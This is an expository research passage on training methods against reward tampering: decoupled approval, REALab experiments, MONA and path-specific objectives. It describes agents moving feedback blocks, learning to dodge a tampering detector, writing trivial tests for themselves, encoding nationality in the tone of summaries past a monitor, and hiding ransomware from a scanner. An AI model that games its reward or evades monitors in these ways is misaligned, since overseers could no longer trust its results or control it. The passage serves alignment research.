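Uesato and colleagues use approval feedback, in which the overseer answers each query about an action by rating how good it would be overall, including its later consequences. If the overseer prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ in state $s$, then the approvals satisfy $\delta(s,a_1) > \delta(s,a_2)$. Because approval already accounts for later consequences, the agent can learn by myopic optimization, taking the action with the highest approval at each step and giving that action no credit for later feedback.

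No algorithm can learn under every possible kind of corruption. If the corruption function always replaced the answer with the same number, for example, the agent would receive no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to the answer to every query:

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s.$$

The offset $c_s$ can differ between states, and the agent's actions can lead to states where it is large. A button that adds ten points to every score the overseer gives fits this assumption.

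### One action to take and one to ask about

Having a person approve each action before the agent carries it out could keep tampering out of the feedback, because the person would score a tampering action before it did any damage. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the wait by ensuring that the action in the query has no influence on what the agent does at that step.

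The simpler of the two algorithms in the paper modifies policy gradients, a standard way of training a neural network to act. The network's parameters $\theta$ determine a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action. After each piece of feedback, training shifts the parameters to make the action in question more likely, by an amount proportional to the feedback. The decoupled version works like this:

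1. Observe the state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the same distribution, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$.
3. Carry out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
4. Receive the observed approval of $k$, which is $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Update the parameters with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

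Moving the parameters along the gradient in the last step makes $k$ more likely. If the agent always asked about the action it took, so that $k = a$, this would be the ordinary algorithm.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, the decoupled update is exactly the update that uncorrupted approval would have produced:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]
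&= E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + E\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + E[c_{s'}]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line only separates the approval from the corruption. The second line holds because the action taken and the query are drawn independently. The corruption depends on the action taken and the gradient depends on the query, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The third line holds because the average gradient is zero. Probabilities sum to one, so making some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. In the ordinary algorithm the second line fails, because the update reinforces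 the same action that causes the corruption.

The proof holds for corruption of any size. The overseer doesn't have to recognise tampering, as long as its approval ranks actions correctly by what they achieve. But the result covers only the average update in a single state. Uesato and colleagues show that this update can't lower expected approval when the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies, but they don't prove that a neural network trained this way ends up with the best policy. No such proof exists for large networks, even when the feedback is uncorrupted.

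### Honest work against tampering

The paper's smallest example has two actions, which we can call honest work and tampering. Honest work has a true approval of 1 and corrupts nothing. Tampering has a true approval of 0 and adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The table shows the approval the agent observes for each combination of action and query.

| Action taken | Query about honest work | Query about tampering |
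|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, so it receives 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. Suppose a decoupled learner takes each action half the time. Its queries about honest work return 1 or 11, depending on which action it took, for an average of 6. Its queries about tampering return 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Honest work therefore scores one point higher on average, as it does in the true approval.

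If one parameter controls the odds of tampering, and $p$ is the probability of tampering, then the average push towards tampering is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two averages. At $p = 0.5$, the ordinary learner gets a push of $0.25 \times (10-1) = 2.25$ towards tampering, while the decoupled learner gets a push of $0.25 \times (6-5) = 0.25$ towards honest work.

Tampering can mislead the ordinary learner even if it usually fails. Suppose an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability $q$. Ordinary training then compares $10q$ with 1, so it favours tampering whenever $q > 0.1$.

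Decoupling protects the learner but makes its feedback noisy. At even odds, each reading lies five points above or below its average, but the difference that matters is only one point. The learner would need about 200 readings for each query for that difference to be twice its standard error. If tampering added 100 points, it would need about 20,000. The corruption leaves the average update unchanged, but large corruption can still slow learning considerably.

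### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The other algorithm in the paper modifies Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate $Q(s,k)$ of how good each action is in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With approval as the feedback, each new reading moves the estimate part of the way towards itself:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d.$$

Drawing the query independently of the action is not enough to make decoupled approval work. When Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example this way, the estimate for tampering was higher than the estimate for honest work on almost every step.

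The cause is confounding. The two draws are independent at any given moment, but both come from the current policy, which changes during training. In periods when the agent mostly tampers, it also mostly asks about tampering. The estimate for tampering is therefore based mainly on feedback from corrupted periods, and the estimate for honest work mainly on feedback from clean ones.

For example, suppose the agent spends half its training tampering 90 per cent of the time and the other half tampering 10 per cent of the time. Honest work has the better average reading in both periods:

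| Period | Average reading for honest work | Average reading for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |
| Tampers 10% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| All readings pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The ranking reverses in the last row because 90% of the queries about tampering come from the first period, when nearly all feedback is inflated, while 90% of the queries about honest work come from the second.

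Uesato and colleagues fix this with an importance-sampling correction, which gives more weight to readings that were unlikely to occur. The learning rate becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a constant, $M(s)$ counts visits to the state and $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability of asking about $k$. A query with probability 0.1 now moves its estimate nine times as far as a query with probability 0.9, which makes up for its rarity. In the example, both periods then count equally for both actions, and the averages return to 6 for honest work and 5 for tampering. The agent must also never stop asking about unpopular actions, so the algorithm keeps a minimum rate of random queries even after random actions have died away.

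With the correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval:

$$Q(s,k) - Q(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k').$$

The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but their order is right. Policy gradients need no separate correction because they don't accumulate readings from different periods in a table of estimates, and the gradient of a logarithm already divides by the probability of the query.

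Uesato and colleagues ran each Q-learning method on the two-action example 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, honest work had the higher estimate for more than 80 per cent of the steps in 98 runs. Without the correction, this happened in 15 runs, generally those with a favourable start, and with ordinary approval it never happened. Decoupled policy gradients met the same criterion in 95 runs. In the runs that failed, the agent started out favouring tampering so strongly that it hardly ever tried anything else.

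The researchers also generated 1,000 random decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients earned more than 80 per cent of the overseer's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35 per cent of them.

### Tampering that favours itself

These guarantees depend on corruption affecting all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings because of what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own observed approval.

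Suppose tampering adds 10 points only when the query is about tampering. Queries about honest work now always return 1. Queries about tampering return 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, for an average of $10p$, where $p$ is again the probability of tampering. The average push towards tampering is

$$p(1-p)(10p - 1).$$

This is negative while $p$ is below 0.1 and positive above it. The agent therefore learns to tamper less if it starts below 10 per cent, but learns to always tamper if it starts above that, as it would at even odds. In general, the threshold is the difference in true approval divided by the size of the boost, so with a boost of 1,000 points the agent would learn to tamper less only if it started below 0.1 per cent.

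Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. The calculation supports them, though only for the average update. It also shows that the starting policy matters here, unlike when corruption affects all queries equally. Designers might meet the condition by first training the agent on demonstrations, so that it hardly ever tampers when decoupled training begins.

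Some departures from the assumption are less harmful. Suppose tampering replaces the next answer with 10, whatever the query was. If the agent is equally likely to tamper or work honestly, answers to queries about honest work average 5.5 and answers to queries about tampering average 5. The advantage of honest work shrinks as tampering becomes more common, but it never reverses.

The personal assistant could corrupt its feedback in either way. If it makes the user more generous with all her ratings, the answers to all queries shift equally, and decoupling removes the incentive to do this. But if it gets her hooked on a game, it raises her approval of that game in particular. Designers of recommender systems worry about this kind of influence, and decoupling protects against it only while the agent rarely tries it.

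### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks in the agent's world. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks, so the feedback channel is not protected. Moving one block distorts a single reading, while moving the other, the base block, also distorts every later reading.

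In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves through a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

The overseer was a neural network taken from an agent that had learned the task from protected rewards. Its approval of an action was the long-term value it predicted for that action, minus the average over all actions, with no added penalty for tampering. Another comparison used ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector that penalised the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode when the suspicion was strong.

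| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Protected rewards (the ideal case) | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
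| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, moved them and ignored the apples. Its observed rewards were about 300 times those of the agent with protected rewards.

In an earlier test on a separate standard agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Adding the detector to training with protected rewards, where tampering brought no benefit, did reduce accidental disturbances from 6 to 2 per cent.

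Most of the improvement over standard training came without decoupling. Agents that myopically maximized approval of their own actions tampered in only 18 to 26 per cent of episodes, because they had no reason to cross the room to reach a block. They gathered apples until they happened to be next to a block, then carried or threw it because that raised the feedback immediately, and afterwards went back to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

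The agent with protected rewards gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent measures accidents. Decoupled policy gradients matched that figure. Decoupled Q-learning did slightly worse, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction may work less well with neural networks than with a table of estimates.

The results are averages over only two training runs per method, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 per cent between runs for most methods, so the drop from 18 to 6 per cent is probably real. For standard agents the rates varied by 20 per cent, which makes the gap between 78 and 84 per cent uninformative. Returns varied by up to one point, so the gain of 0.3 under policy gradients doesn't show that decoupling improved the return.

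In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. This time the simulated overseer had learned to avoid tampering, from a penalty based on the gap between true and observed rewards. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, while every agent trained on approval, with or without decoupling, tampered in 1 to 3 per cent. Decoupling may add little when the overseer already steers the agent away from tampering.

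REALab was also an easier setting in some ways than others would be. Agents could finish the tasks without ever noticing the blocks, whereas an assistant that has to talk to its overseer could hardly avoid influencing her. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust how far away the blocks were, because agents didn't discover tampering when the blocks were too distant, so the tampering rates depend partly on the layout of the room. Uesato and colleagues say that corruption in REALab doesn't strictly satisfy their assumption. But the experiment did not include the kind of tampering that would be hardest for decoupled approval, because moving a block can't permanently raise the feedback for one particular action while leaving the rest alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend REALab as a test that a method should pass before anyone relies on it, and they warn that a method could pass and still fail in the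 real world.

### The second draw as a default action

Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a path-specific objective whose delicate state is the mechanism that produces the feedback. The default policy is the agent's own current policy, and the default action is sampled separately from that policy.

The correspondence is easiest to see in the average feedback for a query $k$ in state $s$:

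$$\delta(s,k) + E_{a \sim \pi}\big[c_{s'}\big].$$

The first term is the candidate action's effect on the overseer's judgement of it, which the designers want to count. The second term is the corruption under the default, and it is the same for every candidate, like the constant in the general definition of a path-specific objective.

Unlike approaches that simulate a default action, decoupled approval has the agent carry out the default, and the candidate action stays hypothetical. The designers therefore don't have to model how the agent might tamper with the feedback mechanism, or what state that mechanism would otherwise have been in. They do need an overseer who can judge the candidate without seeing it carried out.

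Farquhar and colleagues advise against a default that depends on the agent's current policy. Without self-aggrandizing actions, this dependence does no damage in policy gradients, because the corruption averages out within each update, whatever the policy is at the time. In Q-learning, the estimates combine readings taken under different policies, each with its own level of corruption, so without the correction the changing default distorts the comparison between actions. With self-aggrandizing actions, the dependence does damage in both algorithms, because an agent that often tampers gives itself a default under which tampering looks good.

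### Judging actions that nobody carries out

The experiments assumed an overseer whose approval was accurate, free and available at every step. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps. A person answering one query a second without a break would need more than three years to supply that much feedback. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to earlier methods in which agents learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human approval. In those methods, however, people gave feedback on the actions the agent actually took.

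Asking about a different action makes the overseer's job harder. An overseer who watches an agent turn left can see where it ends up, but to judge whether it should have turned right, they must predict the result and may never find out whether they were correct. The prediction should also allow for what this particular agent would do next. A short cut along a cliff may be the best route for an expert but a bad idea for a beginner, who is likely to fall. The simulated overseer approved of actions on the assumption that good decisions would follow, but Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally depend on the agent's own later behaviour and change as the agent improves.

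Larger actions are easier for people to judge. More people could say whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should apply slightly more torque to one joint. Larger actions also make decoupling more necessary, because a single instruction to a capable lower-level system might set off a long series of steps that ends in tampering. Myopic training alone would not discourage such an instruction. Uesato and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help the overseer evaluate larger actions, for example by having two systems argue for and against an action.

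The problem now arises in practice with language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tools, where they could take short cuts such as skipping checks or tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Of two related DeepSeek models, the one with reinforcement learning took such short cuts substantially more often than the other, whose rate was 0.6 per cent. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a setting much like REALab, in which a language model can overwrite the program that scores its code during training. Neither paper tried decoupled approval, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of it on a language model. The nearest experiment, in *MONA*, scored each action by letting a frozen model finish the task, and the cheating returned.

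Applying decoupled approval to the overwritable scoring program would raise a problem that did not arise with the blocks in REALab. The program has to run a piece of code to score its results, and running the code gives it a chance to tamper with the scoring. The query then has the same effects as an action, even though the agent sampled it separately. An overseer could avoid this by reading the code without running it, but would then have to understand what the code does.

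A response can also influence feedback just by being read. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies training on human preferences, where people compare responses written by the model itself. If the model's better-written responses also promote a brand, people choose them for their quality, and further training amplifies the promotion along with the quality. Drawing a separate response to show the user would not help, because the promotion is in the response that people must read to judge. In the two-action example, this would be like a bad action that earns 10 points every time anyone asks about it, so it would beat honest work even if the agent had never carried it out.

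## Short-sighted training on far-sighted approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, has an overseer judge the action the agent takes, whereas decoupled approval requires the overseer to judge actions that nobody carries out. MONA trains each action only on that judgement and the immediate reward, so later rewards never reinforce it. A team at Google DeepMind developed the method in *MONA* to stop agents from learning plans whose separate steps look harmless but together earn an unintended reward. They wanted it to work even when the overseer can't recognise such a plan.

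### Two sources of foresight

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state $s_i$ picks the action $a_i$ that maximizes the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

$$r(s_i,a_i) \;+\; E\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA replaces the whole sum with one number from the overseer:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) \;+\; r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

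Ordinary training discovers by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards later, whether or not anybody understands why. Under MONA, an early action gets credit for a later benefit only if the overseer expects that benefit. The agent can still learn long plans, but each step has to make sense to the overseer. The change to training is small. The team cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, added the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and then used a standard learning algorithm.

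In the causal diagram, one path to the agent's score disappears and two remain:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{action} \to \text{changed world} \to \text{later rewards} &\qquad \text{(cut)}\\
\text{action} \to \text{immediate result} \to \text{reward now} &\qquad \text{(kept)}\\
\text{action} \to \text{immediate result} \to \text{overseer's judgement now} &\qquad \text{(kept)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The action still changes the world and later rewards still arrive, but those rewards are no longer utility nodes for this decision. No path leads from a later state to anything the agent is scored on, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to control the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The incentive to control approval gives it a reason to make the action look better to the overseer than it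 is.

MONA gives the agent no credit for its influence on any later state, and the overseer decides which later effects to count. Designers therefore don't have to separate delicate from robust state or choose a default, as they do with the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender that earns reward for clicks predicted from a user's original tastes. This is a special case of MONA with approval and no environment reward.

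### Cheating within one step

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. *MONA* calls a hack "multi-step" if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. MONA removes the incentive only for these hacks. A chatbot that wins a high rating by agreeing with its user needs just one step, so MONA would still reward it.

MONA also rewards tampering within a single step. It trains the agent on approval of the action just taken, so in the earlier choice between honest work and tampering, it would teach the agent to tamper. Agents trained on approval of their own actions showed this weakness in REALab.

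Decoupled approval is myopic too, so it also gives no credit for the first half of a two-step hack. MONA lacks decoupling's protection against tampering within a step, so it relies on steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The team advises designers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

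The case for MONA therefore depends on single-step hacks being easier to catch. One step gives the agent fewer ways to undermine an evaluation, and it can't take the agent through a series of states that no human has seen. The team presents this as a practical argument and recommends combining MONA with other methods that help overseers judge single steps.

### An agent that writes its own tests

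The first of three experiments, test-driven development, has two steps. In the first, the agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution. A second copy of the model, which doesn't learn, scores whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. In the second step, the agent writes the code and receives a reward equal to the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. The team measured real quality with separate tests that the agent never saw.

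Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also applied the score for the code to the step in which the agent wrote the tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The team thinks this prompt subtly affected learning.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. Asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The ordinary agent's answer was worth 0.016 points more than the correct one because of the length penalty, which an early version of *MONA* gives as 0.002 points per character.

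Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more observed reward but did much worse on the separate tests. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but the MONA agents gained nothing from them and didn't learn to use them.

The MONA agents could also cheat within the second step, by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The team's post on *MONA* reports that some agents did this during the project. The length penalty in the final reward removed any gain in reward from such code, so the penalty, not MONA, addressed this single-step hack.

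### A loan summary that hides nationality

In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The designers want the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that doesn't learn, reads each summary and penalises any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

The team generated the applications so that an agent would gain by using nationality. They first marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses, then reversed 30 per cent of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. An agent that relies on income and expenses is right 70 per cent of the time and averages $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points, while one with access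 to nationality can average 1.

In five runs of each method, ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions, while MONA got roughly the best result possible without using nationality. MONA's observed reward was therefore about 0.6 points lower per decision. The monitor almost never penalized either agent's summaries, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test whether nationality was affecting the decisions, the team changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was English.

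The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning it and conveyed it through tone instead. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which limited the strategies it tried.

A further test gave the agent's summaries to a model that had not learned to decode them. Early in ordinary training, this model made the biased decisions almost as well as the agent did, so a gloomy or cheerful tone was enough to sway a reader that had not learned to decode it. Later in training, the agent did better than the other model, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other. MONA prevents both the slanted tone and this adaptation, because it does not reward the summary for the decision that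 follows.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, up to 50 steps. The camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn slightly less than 1. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2. The designers' true reward subtracts a point for the second box, which makes the trick worth nothing.

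The team calculated perfect approval from the true reward, as the return the best intended policy would go on to earn. With this approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended. With longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Some horizons still gave good performance without hacking, but designers in a real setting wouldn't know where the safe range ended. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, the safe range was longer.

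In ten runs of each method with neural networks, ordinary training led to camera-blocking and MONA led to the intended behaviour. In the early version of the *MONA* paper, however, one of three ordinary runs never learned to block the camera. The team therefore also started MONA with an agent that always did so. The agent unlearned this in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering camera-blocking.

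A longer horizon usually means more reward and more risk, but *MONA* includes a small example where this fails. An agent chooses once between two paths and then collects three rewards:

| Path | First reward | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that counts one reward goes up, one that counts two goes down, and one that counts all three goes up again. The most short-sighted agent gets the best result by luck. It could stumble into a multi-step hack the same way, if the first step happened to look good for another reason. So MONA removes the incentive to set up a multi-step hack, but doesn't guarantee that the agent never carries one out. The team considers accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones the training searches for.

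A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal that they could afford to pay more. But they settled into normal competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

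### Why approval must not depend on results

An overseer could avoid forecasting by letting someone finish the task and approving the action if the result was good. The team tried this with the loan summaries. A second model, kept fixed, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the second model responded to it. This form of approval restored the path from the action, through the changed world, to a later reward.

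This also rules out several automatic ways of producing step-by-step feedback for language models, which work backwards from final results to decide which steps were good. *MONA* arranges the possible kinds of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | Rejects good steps that they couldn't follow up |
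| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | May misjudge a step, but rewards only steps whose value they can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and recommend it |
| Finishes the task and uses the reward they get | The agent may steer them into completing a hack without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
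| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expects the second kind to be the right choice in many cases, and its main language-model experiments used approval of that kind.

The prediction market example shows that an accurate forecast is not enough. In the earlier cats-and-pandas example, one panda post makes the user click every panda link afterwards. An overseer who accurately predicts the user's total clicks would value showing a panda link first at 2.0 and a cat link first at only $0.5 \times (1 + 1.6) = 1.3$, even if four pandas followed the cat. The agent would learn to show pandas, although its training never rewarded it for later clicks. If the overseer leaves out clicks gained by changing the user's tastes, a cat link is worth 0.97 and a panda link 0.78, so the agent shows cats. MONA keeps later rewards out of the agent's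 training signal, but they re-enter through the approval if the overseer forecasts them and approves of whatever raises them.

Seeing results can still help an overseer. Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to discourage flattery, which often looks good until its effects appear. The MONA team accepts that this addresses a single-step hack but argues that it allows multi-step ones again, so they would rather keep results out of the approval and deal with flattery in other ways. This seems reasonable if multi-step hacks are the greater danger, but it leaves the overseer with less evidence about single-step hacks such as flattery, which MONA doesn't solve.

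### Replacing the perfect overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox was calculated using the true reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with an overseer that learned from examples. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

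| Training | Training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | about 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team released. These rows give exact figures for the original result, but Heath didn't repeat the training, so they are not an independent replication.

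The third row is a new result, but it gives little evidence about safety. In about 88 per cent of episodes, the agent neither hacked nor did the task. Its average true return was −0.36, close to the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering for all 50 steps. An agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has little chance to discover that blocking the camera lets it score with two. Heath points out that longer training might lead to better performance or to renewed hacking. Most of the pilot results also come from single runs. An experiment could show that MONA prevented hacking only if ordinary training produced hacking within the same number of steps.

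The result also doesn't show that learned approval makes agents incompetent, because training was about 650 times shorter than in the original experiment and the overseer learned from only 512 examples. The result does illustrate why a hacking rate means little without a success rate.

### What the agent adds

The MONA team argues that an overseer who can judge every step still has reason to use an agent, because judging a step is usually easier than thinking of it. An agent can propose a step the overseer would never have found and explain why it should work, although letting the agent argue its case also makes single-step hacks more likely. The agent can also work faster and at a larger scale than any person could.

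*MONA* supports this answer with a theorem. Suppose an expert follows a policy $\pi$, and the approval for an action is the return $V_\pi$ that the expert would go on to earn from the state $s'$ it leads to. MONA then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s,a) + E[V_\pi(s')] \big).$$

The expert's own action is one of the options, so the chosen action is at least as good as the expert's if the expert takes over afterwards. Making this choice in every state can't lower the total return, so $V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$. An agent that perfectly imitated the expert would only match the expert's return. For example, a chess player may be good at judging positions but overlook strong moves. An agent that checked every legal move and picked the one leading to the position the player rated highest would play at least as well as the player.

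The theorem assumes the expert's ratings are exactly right. If they contain errors, an agent that searches all its options for the highest rating will tend to find ones the expert overrates. The random errors in Camera Dropbox had this kind of effect and made the one-step agent less reliable at the task.

The language-model experiments provide some evidence that an agent can improve under an overseer no stronger than itself, because the same model served as both. But much of the useful feedback came from the second step, when the agent ran its code or learned whether its loan decision was correct. In the coding task, the agent also started with a prompt to do badly.

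Training with MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. The team's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. Such a move would be difficult or impossible for an agent to learn with MONA. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, MONA discourages baffling plans that score well, whether they are brilliant ideas or hacks.

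A participant in the discussion of *MONA* worried that an agent trained to please a judge at every step would learn actions that look good but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Shah also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which prevents simple mistakes without revealing how the task turns out. He further suggested grouping perhaps 100 small actions into one step.

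For harder tasks, another participant suggested having AI systems debate which of two next steps is better until a human rater is convinced. Raters would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one. This would keep the agent's reasoning understandable but would require more steps and more human effort.

The experiments don't show how competitive MONA would be on ordinary work. The team built its environments to contain multi-step hacks, so agents that avoided them did better on the true measure while earning less observed reward. Where the reward is accurate and no such hack exists, MONA would weaken the agent's planning without any benefit.

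In 2025 the team considered the systems of the time too weak to need MONA, so it advised against using it on them and recommended better monitoring first. It also warned against using a monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training. Suppose an agent that has to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, but is penalised when a scanner detects malicious code. Ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was a useful step, even if the overseer had never considered that compression could hide code from the scanner.

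## What the agent still optimizes and still causes

Path-specific objectives, decoupled approval and MONA all remove certain causal paths from what training rewards. The agent still optimizes as hard as any other agent along the remaining paths. For example, an agent with a path-specific objective has reason to do whatever would increase its reward if the delicate state followed its default. This can include acquiring money, computing power, users or influence over people, as long as the benefit doesn't depend on changing the delicate state.

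In the cats-and-pandas example, suppose the recommender can also send pushy notifications that make the user visit twice as often. It can either send the notifications or switch its usual feed from cats to pandas, but not both. An ordinary system compares $2 \times 0.97 = 1.94$ expected clicks from the notifications with 2.0 from pandas, and switches to pandas. If the designers cut the path through her tastes, pandas are worth only 0.66, so the system stops trying to change her tastes and pesters her with notifications.

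The agent is indifferent to its effects through the cut path, whether they are small or large, helpful or harmful. The cut also disables any safeguard in the reward that depends on the delicate state. Suppose the reward deducts ten points for each user who becomes an extremist. The path-specific calculation assumes that users' opinions follow the default, so the deduction is the same for every candidate action and doesn't affect the agent's choice. To have any effect, the deduction would have to be a separate term that uses their actual opinions.

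An invented example shows how much harm the agent can ignore. An agency scores its forecasting system on how much its economic forecasts help firms to plan. Forecasts also affect the economy through the public's reaction to them, and the designers cut this path so that the system has no reason to bring about the events it predicts. The system can publish one of two forecasts:

| Forecast | Value through the kept path | Cost of the public's reaction | Total value |
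|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The system compares 3 with 2 and publishes the bold forecast, which sets off a panic. It would do the same if the panic reduced total value by 10,000, even if its model predicted the panic perfectly. An agent that maximized total value would publish the cautious forecast. Designers who know how much harm a panic does would therefore do better to include that harm in the reward and let the agent count its influence along that path.

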